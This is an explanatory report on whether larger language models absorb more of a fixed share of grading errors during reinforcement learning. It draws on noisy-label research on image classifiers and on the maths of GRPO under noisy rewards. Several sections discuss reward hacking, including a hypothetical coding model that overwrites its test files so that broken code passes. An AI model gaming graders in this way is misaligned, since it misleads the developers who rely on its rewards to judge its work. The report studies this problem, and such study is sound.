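# Do Larger Models Absorb More of a Fixed Share of Wrong Reward?

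## What it means for a model to absorb wrong reward

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Graders make mistakes, so training also reinforces some wrong behaviour. It is an open question whether a larger model learns more of this wrong behaviour than a smaller one when the proportion of grading mistakes is the same.

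Suppose a coding model trains on 1,000 programming tasks. Each task has a grader, a small program that runs the model's code and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In 100 of the tasks, the grader is faulty and passes some code that does not work or fails some that does. The developer does not know which 100 tasks these are and trains on all 1,000. The *error share*, written ε, is the fraction of training items or reward readings that are wrong, here 10% of items.

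Faults on this scale occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, are wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Graders also reject correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 responses that a mathematics checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

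### From a grade to a change in behaviour

A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are whole responses. The *reward* is the score a response gets. The *true reward* is the score it would get if the grader measured exactly what the designers want, and a *flawed reward* is a training reward that differs from the true reward on some responses.

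When no program can check a response, such as an explanation of an idea in economics, developers train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human or AI preferences to score responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*RLVR*) uses a program or a reference answer instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The grader tests the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and the reward is 1 if all three outputs are right. A function that only stored those three outputs would also earn a reward of 1.

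A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (*GRPO*), samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to its group. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy, and that GRPO does without it by estimating the expected reward from the group's own scores. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of response i is

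Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose the coding model writes eight programs for one task and two of them work. With correct grading, each working program gets an advantage of 1.73 and each broken one gets −0.58. If the grader wrongly passes one broken program, that program and the two working ones each get 1.29. Training then pushes the model towards the broken program as strongly as towards each working one. It also pushes the model towards the working programs less strongly than it would with correct grading.

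When all eight programs get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A grader that passes every program therefore wastes the task but does no other harm. When a program cheats its way to a pass, its advantage depends on how many of the others pass. The advantage is 2.65 if the other seven fail, but only 0.38 if six of them pass honestly. A larger model may find the cheat more often, but on tasks it can already solve, each cheat gets a smaller advantage. We cannot tell from the algorithm alone which effect is larger.

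### Three learning problems with the same error share

The figure of 10% leaves open what sort of fault the graders have, and the sort of fault decides what there is to learn.

A *resampled error* arises afresh each time the grader scores a response. For example, an overloaded test server might report the opposite verdict in one grading out of ten. If it grades 1,000 tasks once each, about 100 grades will be wrong, on different tasks each time, so the model has no fixed wrong answer to learn. A working program receives an average reward of 0.9 and a broken one 0.1, so working programs still score higher over many gradings. The difference between those two rates is Youden's index J, which is important in the theory of such errors. More samples help under resampled error because the model learns from the average reward.

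A *persistent error* belongs to one training item and recurs whenever training uses that item. For example, the author of the Fibonacci test might type 54 where the tenth number should be 55, and 99 other tasks might contain unrelated slips. Correct code fails these tasks on every pass. The model can earn the reward only by producing each task's particular wrong output, which requires *memorization*, or fitting individual training items, including wrong ones, without learning a rule that covers them. Under GRPO, the model must also produce the wrong output at least once by itself, because a task has no effect while all the model's programs fail it.

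An *exploitable error* follows a rule that a model can learn and reuse on new tasks. For example, 100 of the tasks might keep the test file in a folder where the model's own code can overwrite it with a test that always passes. Once the model discovers this, it can use the trick on all 100 tasks and on any later task with the same weakness. Earning flawed reward without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. The effect of an exploitable error depends on whether the model finds the trick and how far the habit then spreads.

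These errors are not sharply distinct, since a persistent error can become an exploitable one. If one contractor wrote all 100 faulty tests, counted from 1 instead of 0 throughout, and laid out the tasks in a recognisable way, a model could learn the contractor's mistake as a rule.

Gupta and Joshi sort the research in a similar way. They distinguish random errors, errors that the policy can learn to trigger, and systematic errors that it cannot trigger, and they conclude that an error's structure matters more than its rate. An experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. They trained models on decimal arithmetic and planted faults in an otherwise exact grader. One faulty grader accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the right one. Another accepted them on only one side, so it passed fewer wrong answers at the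 outset, but it led to worse results.

Claims about tolerance to wrong reward therefore need to be read with the type of error in mind. In the controlled experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) redraw the errors each time a task comes up, and they state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Their results are reassuring only about errors that are redrawn in this way.

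### Measuring absorption

*Absorption* is how much more often a trained model does what only the flawed reward favours than a model of the same size trained on clean reward. As a difference between two rates:

absorption = rate after flawed training − rate after clean training

Both rates should be measured on tasks outside the training set. In the example of the overwritable test file, the rate is the share of new tasks on which the model overwrites the tests. The comparison with a clean-trained model of the same size is necessary because every model makes some mistakes even without a grader rewarding them, and small models usually make more.

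Suppose a small model errs in the rewarded way 12% of the time after flawed training and 4% after clean training, while a large model does so 9% and 1% of the time. Absorption is 8 percentage points in each, although comparing only the rates after flawed training would suggest that size protects. The large model's rate is lower because it is more accurate under both kinds of training. Ratios would suggest that the large model absorbs more, since flawed training multiplied its error rate by nine and only tripled the small model's. The difference counts actual harm, eight extra bad responses in every hundred from either model, but the ratio is also worth reporting where clean rates are close to zero.

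Experiments often report other quantities instead of absorption, such as the model's fit to the wrong training items. This fit is the share of the 100 faulty tasks on which the model gives the output that the faulty grader accepts. A model that memorizes well could reach 100% on those tasks and still behave properly on every new task.

Absorption is also different from a loss of accuracy on clean tests. Accuracy can fall without any absorption, because resampled errors slow learning, and a model that has learned less makes more mistakes of every kind. Absorption can also happen without changing accuracy. If the coding model overwrites test files only on tasks it would have failed anyway, its score on tamper-proof tests stays the same even though its behaviour is much worse.

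The gap between flawed and true reward is a closer measure of absorption, and it is useful as a warning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" for each response as its true reward minus its flawed reward. But a gap can exist even when training has taught the model nothing bad. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which leaky coding tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tasks moved by 0.20. The gap also tends to shrink as models improve, because a grader can wrongly pass only programs that do not work, and better models write fewer of them. A larger model could therefore have a smaller gap even if it absorbed just as much wrong reward.

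For resampled error, absorption should be close to zero at any model size, because the flawed reward favours no particular wrong behaviour. The error instead lowers accuracy or lengthens training, so measuring its effect requires comparing the model's accuracy with that of a clean-trained model of the same size.

### What to hold equal across sizes

In this report, *scale* means parameter count within one model family, unless the text specifies pretraining data, training compute or general ability. Models from different families or generations usually differ in several of these respects at once. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, because they share an architecture. Even within one family, size is an imperfect measure of ability, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022)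 point out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

Experimenters must also decide when to stop training each model. The simplest choice is to train every model for the same number of steps on the same data, but larger models learn more from each step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a larger model needs fewer tokens and steps to reach a given loss. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where larger models had lower test error after the same amount of data. A larger model is therefore further along after the same number of steps, and this may explain a difference that appears to come from size.

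Comparing models at equal compute shifts the handicap to the larger model, which gets fewer steps because each one takes more compute. Under this comparison, Tan and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, which they attributed to its extra steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats parameters, update steps, and the number and length of sampled responses as one allocation problem, in which more of one leaves less compute for the others. A third option is to stop training each model when it reaches the same true reward. This removes the larger model's lead in skill, but the larger model will usually have received fewer wrong grades by then.

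These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models. In another invented case, suppose a large model discovers the overwritable test file after 100 updates and a small one after 300. Each update takes ten times as much compute for the large model. The large model solves 70% of clean test tasks after 150 updates, and the small one does so after 400.

| Held equal | Small model's updates | Large model's updates | Which model overwrites tests |
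|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 250 | 250 | Large only |
| Compute | 500 | 50 | Small only |
| True reward (70% solved) | 400 | 150 | Both |

The models are the same in every row. Readers can make all three comparisons only if an experiment records behaviour throughout training rather than at a single checkpoint. If the runs are short, readers can also mistake a difference in speed for a difference in where the models end up. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) separates the level at which performance settles from how efficiently training uses compute to reach it. Some of the training choices in its experiments became unstable only beyond 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

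The amount of error also has to be defined carefully, as either a share or a number of tasks, because larger models often train on more data. If the large coding model gets 10,000 tasks, a fixed share of 10% means 1,000 faulty ones, while a fixed number of 100 means a share of only 1%. For resampled error, what matters is the share, because sound grades have to outweigh wrong ones. For exploitable error, the number may matter more, since a single loophole can be enough. Training can also repeat tasks. With total training volume held constant, Tan and colleagues could reuse the same problems up to 25 times without significant harm, though 100 times led to overfitting. They did not study wrong grades, but if the errors were persistent, 25 passes would leave the share at 10% and show the model each wrong answer 25 times.

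The share of tasks with faulty graders also differs from the share of verdicts that are wrong. If the model writes eight programs for each of 1,000 tasks, the graders return 8,000 verdicts. Suppose the tests for 100 of those tasks each miss a bug that appears in one of the eight programs. Then 100 verdicts are wrong, or 1.25%. This share can change during training. Egashira and colleagues found that a grader with a lenient margin was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers by about step 50. When the model can exploit errors, an experimenter can fix the share of tasks that contain a loophole, but the share of wrong rewards depends on what the model learns to do, and may differ between a small model and a large one.

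## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels, from small networks to large

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on the training pictures. Classifiers take little compute to train and labels are easy to corrupt, so researchers have studied network size and wrong labels together for much longer than they have studied wrong reward. Most of the experiments use MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 is similar but has a hundred categories.

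Experimenters usually pick a random share of the training pictures and change their labels once, before training starts. The wrong labels then stay the same on every pass through the data, or *epoch*, so they are persistent errors. In some experiments the new label is a random category, which is occasionally the right one, so fewer labels are wrong than the stated share suggests. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) point out in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that with ten categories, corrupting 20% of labels this way leaves only 18% wrong.

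### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label, and a network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on those labels. It scored 9.8% on new pictures, about what guessing would achieve, while the same network scored 86% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, another network fitted 95% of about a million random labels. These results counted against a common explanation at the time for the success of large networks, which was that their design, or the restraints that engineers added to training, kept them from fitting noise.

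Because the random labels stayed the same in every epoch, the result bears on persistent errors and says little about resampled ones.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. A network can evidently memorize wrong labels and learn from correct ones in the same training run. They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters, or about 103,000 for CIFAR-10, can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each.

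Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, trained networks of 64 widths (the number of pattern detectors in each layer) on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The smallest networks could not fit every label. They fitted mostly the correct ones and almost none of the wrong ones. Networks with a width of about 15 or more fitted every label, so the fit to wrong labels grows with size only up to that width. Absorption, though, depends on how the networks classify new pictures.

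### How far a memorized mistake spreads

A network that fits a wrong label gets that picture wrong, and the harm elsewhere depends on whether it gives similar pictures the same wrong answer. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) uses curve fitting to show that the harm elsewhere can be small. A polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted to noisy points by the same step-by-step method that trains networks, passes through every point but still follows the true curve closely, except in narrow spikes around the bad points. By analogy, a large network might store each wrong label as an isolated exception.

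Deep networks behave differently. Gamba and colleagues made slightly degraded copies of each training picture and checked what the networks predicted for them. When a picture was mislabelled, large networks confidently gave its copies the same wrong label. The abrupt changes appeared in medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data. Large networks still made fewer mistakes on new pictures overall. Gamba and colleagues suggest this is because large networks are also more consistent around correctly labelled pictures, which are the majority.

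*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies such overfitting by the test error that remains when training data are plentiful. Overfitting is *benign* if the error approaches the best achievable even though the model has fitted every wrong label. It is *catastrophic* if the model ends up no better than guessing, and *tempered* if the error settles in between.

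A simple example of tempered overfitting is a program that gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If 20% of the training labels are wrong at random, about 20% of new pictures will get a wrong label, however large the training set grows. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) note in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* that neural networks usually show tempered overfitting too. Some of the error in the training labels therefore reaches new pictures, and the network's size raises or lowers that amount.

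### Double descent

Classical statistics predicted that test error would follow a U shape as models grew, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer network at many widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% wrong labels. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak, and then fell again, which is why the pattern is called double descent.

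The peak comes near the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest size at which the network can fit almost all its training labels. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the curve only flattened there. Wrong labels produced a peak and moved it towards larger networks, since fitting them takes more capacity. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a similar contrast for two-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits. Test error fell steadily with width when the labels were clean, but rose to a peak when 10% or 20% were wrong.

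A cubic curve through four points helps to explain the peak. Only one cubic passes through all four, so one misplaced point bends the entire curve. Similarly, effectively only one solution fits the data for a network at the threshold, and fitting the wrong labels distorts it everywhere. A larger network has many solutions that fit, and training tends to find one that the wrong labels distort less. Nakkiran and colleagues present this as an intuition with theoretical support only in linear models. They also found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped significantly near the threshold, which supports the intuition because averaging would reduce distortions that differ between networks.

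*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures how many parameters a network effectively uses for a given set of pictures. Beyond the threshold, the number kept rising for training pictures but fell for test pictures. Networks seem to use the extra capacity to memorize, while their predictions on new pictures become simpler.

The threshold also depends on training. Nakkiran and colleagues define *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure brings training error close to zero. Longer training increases this number, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run, with its test error falling, rising and falling again. If an experiment stops every network after the same number of epochs, one may be at its peak while another is past it. Stopping early helps mainly near the threshold. More data can also hurt a network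 of fixed size by moving the threshold closer to it. In one translation experiment, some networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

Double descent is older than deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by the physicist Manfred Opper about three decades earlier, and shows that it also occurs in linear models. Its practical importance now looks limited. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that suitable *regularization*, meaning any restraint on how closely a model fits its data, should remove the peak. They add that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show one. Developers of large language models therefore have little reason to expect a peak at a particular size.

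### Why loss can rise again at large widths

Xue and colleagues found that the second descent, which had seemed to settle the question in favour of large networks, does not always last. When label noise is high enough relative to the amount of data, test loss reaches a minimum at a medium width and then rises again as the network gets wider. They call this rise the *final ascent*.

Their theory uses a simplified network that predicts a number instead of a category. Each example has d input numbers, and its true answer is a weighted sum of them. The label is the true answer plus a random error with variance σ². The network's first layer computes p random combinations of the inputs, where p is the width. Training changes only the second layer, minimizing the squared error on n examples plus a common regularization penalty known as weight decay, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights.

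Test loss is the average squared error on new examples with correct answers. It has three parts:

test loss = bias² + clean variance + noise variance

Bias is the error of the network's average prediction over many training runs, each on fresh data. Variance measures how far individual predictions scatter around that average. Clean variance is the scatter that would remain if every label were correct, and noise variance is the part that label errors add. As the network gets wider, bias falls, clean variance rises and then falls, and noise variance keeps rising.

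Xue and colleagues derived a formula for noise variance when n, d and p are all very large and there are many more examples than inputs. Let γ = p/d be the width relative to the number of inputs, λ₀ = λd/n the rescaled penalty, and κ = σ²d/n the label noise relative to the amount of data. Then

noise variance = (κ/2) × [γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1) / √(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1)]

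The value is zero at zero width and approaches κ as width increases. The inputs can be treated as d independent directions in which examples can differ. A network with fewer than d features can respond to only some of these directions, and label errors along the others cannot affect its predictions. Adding features lets the network respond to more directions. Once it can respond to all of them, further features weaken the penalty's effect on each one, so more of the noise reaches the predictions. More data reduce noise variance because label errors average out over more examples, which is why n appears in the denominator of κ.

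Setting λ₀ = 0.05 and κ = 0.64 gives these values:

| Relative width γ | Bias² + clean variance | Noise variance | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.270 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.455 | 0.566 |
| 1.2 | 0.046 | 0.502 | 0.548 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

The best of these widths is 1.2. Beyond it, widening the network removes little more bias but keeps adding variance from the noise. With four times as much data and the same label noise, κ drops to 0.16. The best width in the table is then 2, and the loss rises only from 0.150 at that width to 0.158 at a width of 10. The rise is also limited because noise variance cannot exceed κ.

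The theorem does not cover every case. In simulations with few examples and a weak penalty, noise variance rose and then fell, with no final ascent. A stronger penalty made the ascent more pronounced, mostly by lowering the loss at medium widths, so part of the effect comes from medium networks doing better rather than large ones doing worse.

### The final ascent in real networks

Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained each network on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 data, with 20% of the labels wrong. A weight decay of 0.0005 produced ordinary double descent, and doubling it to 0.001 produced the final ascent. Whether large or medium widths work best can therefore depend on one training setting, even when the kind of network and the share of wrong labels stay the same.

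As the theory predicts, the ascent depended on the amount of data. With 60% wrong labels, it appeared when the networks trained on a twentieth of the original data and disappeared when they trained on half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10. The ascent also occurred in vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, and under training methods meant to resist wrong labels.

The kind of error also mattered. In some runs the wrong labels followed a rule, such as labelling cats as dogs and trucks as cars. On the full CIFAR-10 data, patterned errors in 30% of the labels were enough to produce the ascent, while random errors in 40% were not. On CIFAR-100 the difference was less clear.

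To study real label errors, the team used Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs in which some pictures come from web searches that returned the wrong car model. Because of broken links and files, 29% of the labels were wrong in one version they used and 71% in the other. Changing the width of this network was impractical, so they varied its *density*, the fraction of weights that training can adjust. Test loss was lowest at an intermediate density in both versions. This supports the claim that more trainable parameters can hurt, but it does not test the effect of width.

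Most of these results concern test loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones, so a rise in loss does not always mean more wrong answers. In a separate experiment with networks that told dogs from aeroplanes, Xue and colleagues estimated how sharply a network's output could change with its input. This estimate was lower for wider networks after training on clean labels, but higher for them when 40% of labels were wrong. Label noise can evidently reverse the usual tendency of larger networks to learn smoother functions.

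### Correct rules behind wrong outputs

A network that gives wrong answers may still have learned the right rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied this with modular arithmetic. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Because the correct rule is known exactly, the researchers could look for it inside the network.

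They trained two-layer networks with between 17 and 4,097 hidden units on half of all possible sums, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy followed double descent, and beyond the threshold larger networks generally did at least as well as smaller ones. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks. With some activation functions (the formulas that units apply to their inputs), accuracy eventually stopped rising as the networks got wider.

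When 80% of the labels were wrong, the networks answered new sums poorly but still contained the correct rule. Networks that learn modular addition from clean data represent numbers as waves, with each hidden unit tuned mainly to one frequency. Liu and Lu kept each unit's strongest frequency and deleted the rest, and the filtered networks answered new sums almost perfectly. The deleted frequencies held most of the memorized labels.

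A milder version of the method also worked on a transformer, raising its accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%. Before filtering, the transformer matched all its training labels, including the wrong ones. After filtering, it matched only 36.8% of the wrong ones.

Recovering the rule at 80% noise is less surprising given that the wrong labels were spread evenly over 112 alternatives. Each alternative appeared in about 0.7% of cases and the correct answer in 20%, and no competing rule fitted the data. The filter also relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves. When Liu and Lu instead tried removing whole units responsible for memorizing, the improvement was much smaller, because the rule and the memorized labels were mixed across the same units.

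Image classifiers show a similar separation between the hidden layers and the output. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden layers of networks trained on clean and partly wrong labels. In very wide networks, the hidden layers carried nearly the same information when the noise was moderate, and the damage appeared close to the output. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a simple classifier on the hidden layers of networks that had memorized wrong labels. For one standard network on CIFAR-10, this classifier was up to 2.2 times as accurate on new pictures as the network itself. They had trained the networks without the usual safeguards against overfitting, which left more room for improvement than usual.

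The evidence on how readily larger networks memorize is mixed. Liu and Lu found that larger networks memorized their training labels faster. When every training step used the whole dataset, the networks briefly learned wrong labels faster than correct ones early in training. But prior learning can slow memorization. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) took a network that had learned from clean labels and trained it on a picture of a deer labeled "cat". It needed 99 steps to learn the new label, while a copy that had learned from 50% wrong labels needed only two. The two networks were the same size, so the experiment shows an effect of accuracy. A large pretrained language model has both more capacity, which may speed up memorization, and more prior knowledge, which may slow it down.

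### Errors that follow a pattern

Random wrong labels don't push a network toward any particular mistake on new pictures, but patterned errors do. If many cats are labeled "dog", the network can learn that some or all cats are dogs, and we can measure absorption directly as the extra share of new cats that it classifies as dogs.

Gamba and colleagues tested how network size affects test error when wrong labels are concentrated in some categories. They picked 20 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and corrupted 80% of the labels in each. At large widths, test error fell a second time, as usual, for the 80 untouched categories but not for the corrupted ones. Averaging over all categories would have hidden this difference. However, the corrupted categories are an extreme case because most of their labels were wrong.

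The closest parallel to an exploitable error comes from research on misleading features. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why a larger network can rely more on such a feature even when every label is correct.

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 950 of them showing cows on grass or camels on sand. A network that judges by background gets those 950 right and must memorize the 50 exceptions. Judging by the animal's shape works in principle on any background, but perhaps 100 of the animals are partly hidden, and the network would have to memorize those. A small network that cannot memorize many pictures has to learn something about shape to get the exceptions right. A large network can fit every photograph by using the background and memorizing the 50 exceptions,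 which requires less memorization than using shape. It will then do well on new photographs on average, but badly on cows in the desert.

A grader with a loophole, such as the overwritable test file, offers a similar shortcut. But the background indicates the right label in 95% of the photographs, while a loophole might exist in only 10% of tasks, so a policy that tried to exploit it on every task would usually fail. The policy would have to learn where the loophole exists, and a larger model may be better at that.

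### What carries over to reward

Several of these findings should also apply to reward. Large models have ample capacity to memorize wrong reference answers, and can do so without ruining their behaviour on other tasks. The amount of data matters as well as the error share when errors are random, because with ten times as many tasks and the same error share, random errors have more chance to cancel out, whereas patterned errors do not cancel this way.

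The main difference is that the label gives a classifier the wrong answer. Each time a cat mislabelled "dog" comes up, training raises the probability of "dog", even if the network had given it a probability near zero. A policy must produce the wrong answer, such as the 54 that the faulty Fibonacci test expected, before the reward can reinforce it.

Suppose a small model gives the rewarded wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts. With eight attempts per pass and 25 passes, it has an 18% chance of giving that answer at least once. A larger, more accurate model that gives it once in 10,000 attempts has a 2% chance. The larger model could memorize the wrong answer more easily, but it is less likely to produce it during training.

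A grader that passes faulty programs can reward many different mistakes, so even an accurate model will sometimes earn reward for bad code. If the rewarded behaviour takes skill, as finding a way to overwrite a test file might, a larger model may well produce it before a smaller one does.

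## The mathematics of reinforcement learning with a fixed error rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random grading errors only slow reinforcement learning down or also change where it ends up. They concluded that if the errors are random, Youden's index J alone determines the direction of learning. The number of parameters does not appear in their equations, so any effect of model size has to come through the quantities that do, such as the policy's accuracy, or through errors that violate their assumptions.

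### From error rates to the advantage gap

Consider a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The grader returns 1 or 0 and can make two kinds of mistake. It rejects a correct answer with probability FN, the false negative rate, and accepts a wrong answer with probability FP, the false positive rate. Correct answers therefore earn reward at the rate 1 − FN and wrong answers at the rate FP. J is the difference between the two:

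J = 1 − FN − FP

J is 1 for a grader that is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of correctness, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

In a large group, the mean reward that GRPO subtracts is close to the expected reward q:

q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p × FP = (1 − FN) − Jp

Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The expected advantage is Jp/σ for a correct answer and −J(1 − p)/σ for a wrong one. The gap between them is

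advantage gap = J/σ

Suppose the policy is wrong half the time, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Then J is 0.7, q is 0.55 and σ is 0.497, so the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is 1.41. With a perfect grader, J is 1 and σ is 0.5, so the gap is 2.00. At this level of accuracy, the grader's errors reduce the gap by about 30%.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The gap is then exactly J, and Gupta and Joshi note that J alone gives the exact scaling only for these versions.

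### An equation for the probability of a wrong answer

Let z be the log-odds of a wrong answer, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each update moves z by an amount proportional to the advantage of the sampled answer times the slope of that answer's log-probability. The slope is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a correct one. Averaging over both kinds of answer gives

average change in z ∝ −p(1 − p) × J/σ

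A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If t counts updates and η is the learning rate, then

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so J alone decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become less likely and p falls towards 0.
- If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. Because groups are finite, p still drifts at random.
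- If J is below zero, wrong answers become more likely and p rises towards 1.

A language model can be right or wrong in many ways, so Rad and colleagues also group responses by recurring lines of reasoning. This adds a positive factor to the equation, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. The factor is largest when the policy has one way of being right and one way of being wrong. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over a hundred lines of reasoning, learning is about half as fast. When J is positive, training concentrates the correct answers on the line of reasoning that was most common among them at the start, while the remaining wrong answers spread out more evenly.

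### Whether noise changes only the speed

In this analysis, noise changes how fast the policy learns, but p reaches the same limit for any J above zero. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate." They estimate that training with a grader at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many updates as training with a perfect one.

The slowdown is not constant, however, because σ also depends on p and on the error rates. These are the gaps at different levels of accuracy for the grader in the example above:

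| Wrong answers (p) | Gap with clean reward | Gap with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives | Speed relative to clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 23% |

With clean reward, a rare wrong answer receives a large negative advantage because almost every other answer in its group passes. With false negatives, some correct answers also fail, so the wrong answer's advantage is less negative. In a numerical solution of the equation, the policy then needs about 1.5 times as many updates as with clean reward to go from 50% wrong to 10% wrong, and about 2.6 times as many to go from 50% to 1%. In the long run, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. A noisy run will therefore finish with lower accuracy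 than a clean run of the same length, even if the eventual limit is the same. Rad and colleagues stopped their runs after 1,410 updates and do not determine the eventual limit.

Two graders with the same J can also slow learning by different amounts. Suppose one grader's only error is rejecting 70% of correct answers, and another's is accepting 70% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3 for both. When the policy is wrong 90% of the time, the gap is 1.76 with the first grader and 0.68 with the second. When the policy is wrong 10% of the time, the values swap. False positives therefore slow a weak policy more than false negatives do, and the reverse is true for a strong policy. If a larger model starts out more accurate than a smaller one, the same grader can slow the two by different amounts, even though neither is more inclined to learn wrong behaviour.

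The end point does change if developers penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, as they often do with a measure called KL divergence. The policy then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. If the original model is wrong with probability p₀, the balance is at

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − k × (J/σ) × p(1 − p)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. With p₀ = 0.5 and k = 10, the policy settles at about 7% wrong answers with clean reward and 12% with the noisy grader. More training will not close this difference. With a penalty, then, even purely random errors can lower final accuracy.

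### Flipping a whole group of grades

Plesner and colleagues derive a simpler result for errors that affect a whole group of responses at once. With probability ε, the grader inverts every grade in the group, so each reward r becomes 1 − r. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign. If A is the clean advantage, then

expected advantage = (1 − ε)A + ε(−A) = (1 − 2ε)A

They write p for the flip probability ε, so their expression is (1 − 2p)A. In the earlier example of eight programs, two of which work, a 10% chance of a flip changes the expected advantages from 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.39 and −0.46. Every expected advantage shrinks by 20%. The expected direction stays correct as long as ε is below one half.

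A variant makes two independent random decisions for the whole group, whether to reject all the correct answers and whether to accept all the wrong ones. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. If only one happens, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. With 10% false negatives and 20% false positives, 72% of groups keep their advantages, 2% have them reversed and 26% have them set to zero. The expected advantage is 0.7A, which is J times the clean value.

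The scaling no longer holds when the grader flips each response independently. The expected rewards are the same as under whole-group flips, but the standard deviation varies with which grades flip. With 10% independent flips, the expected advantage of a working program falls to 78% of its clean value when two of the eight programs work, and to 70% when only one does. Independent flips also add noise to groups that would otherwise have no effect on training. If all eight programs are broken, a whole-group flip passes all of them and every advantage stays at zero. Independent flips pass at least one of them in 57% of groups, and training then reinforces broken programs at random.

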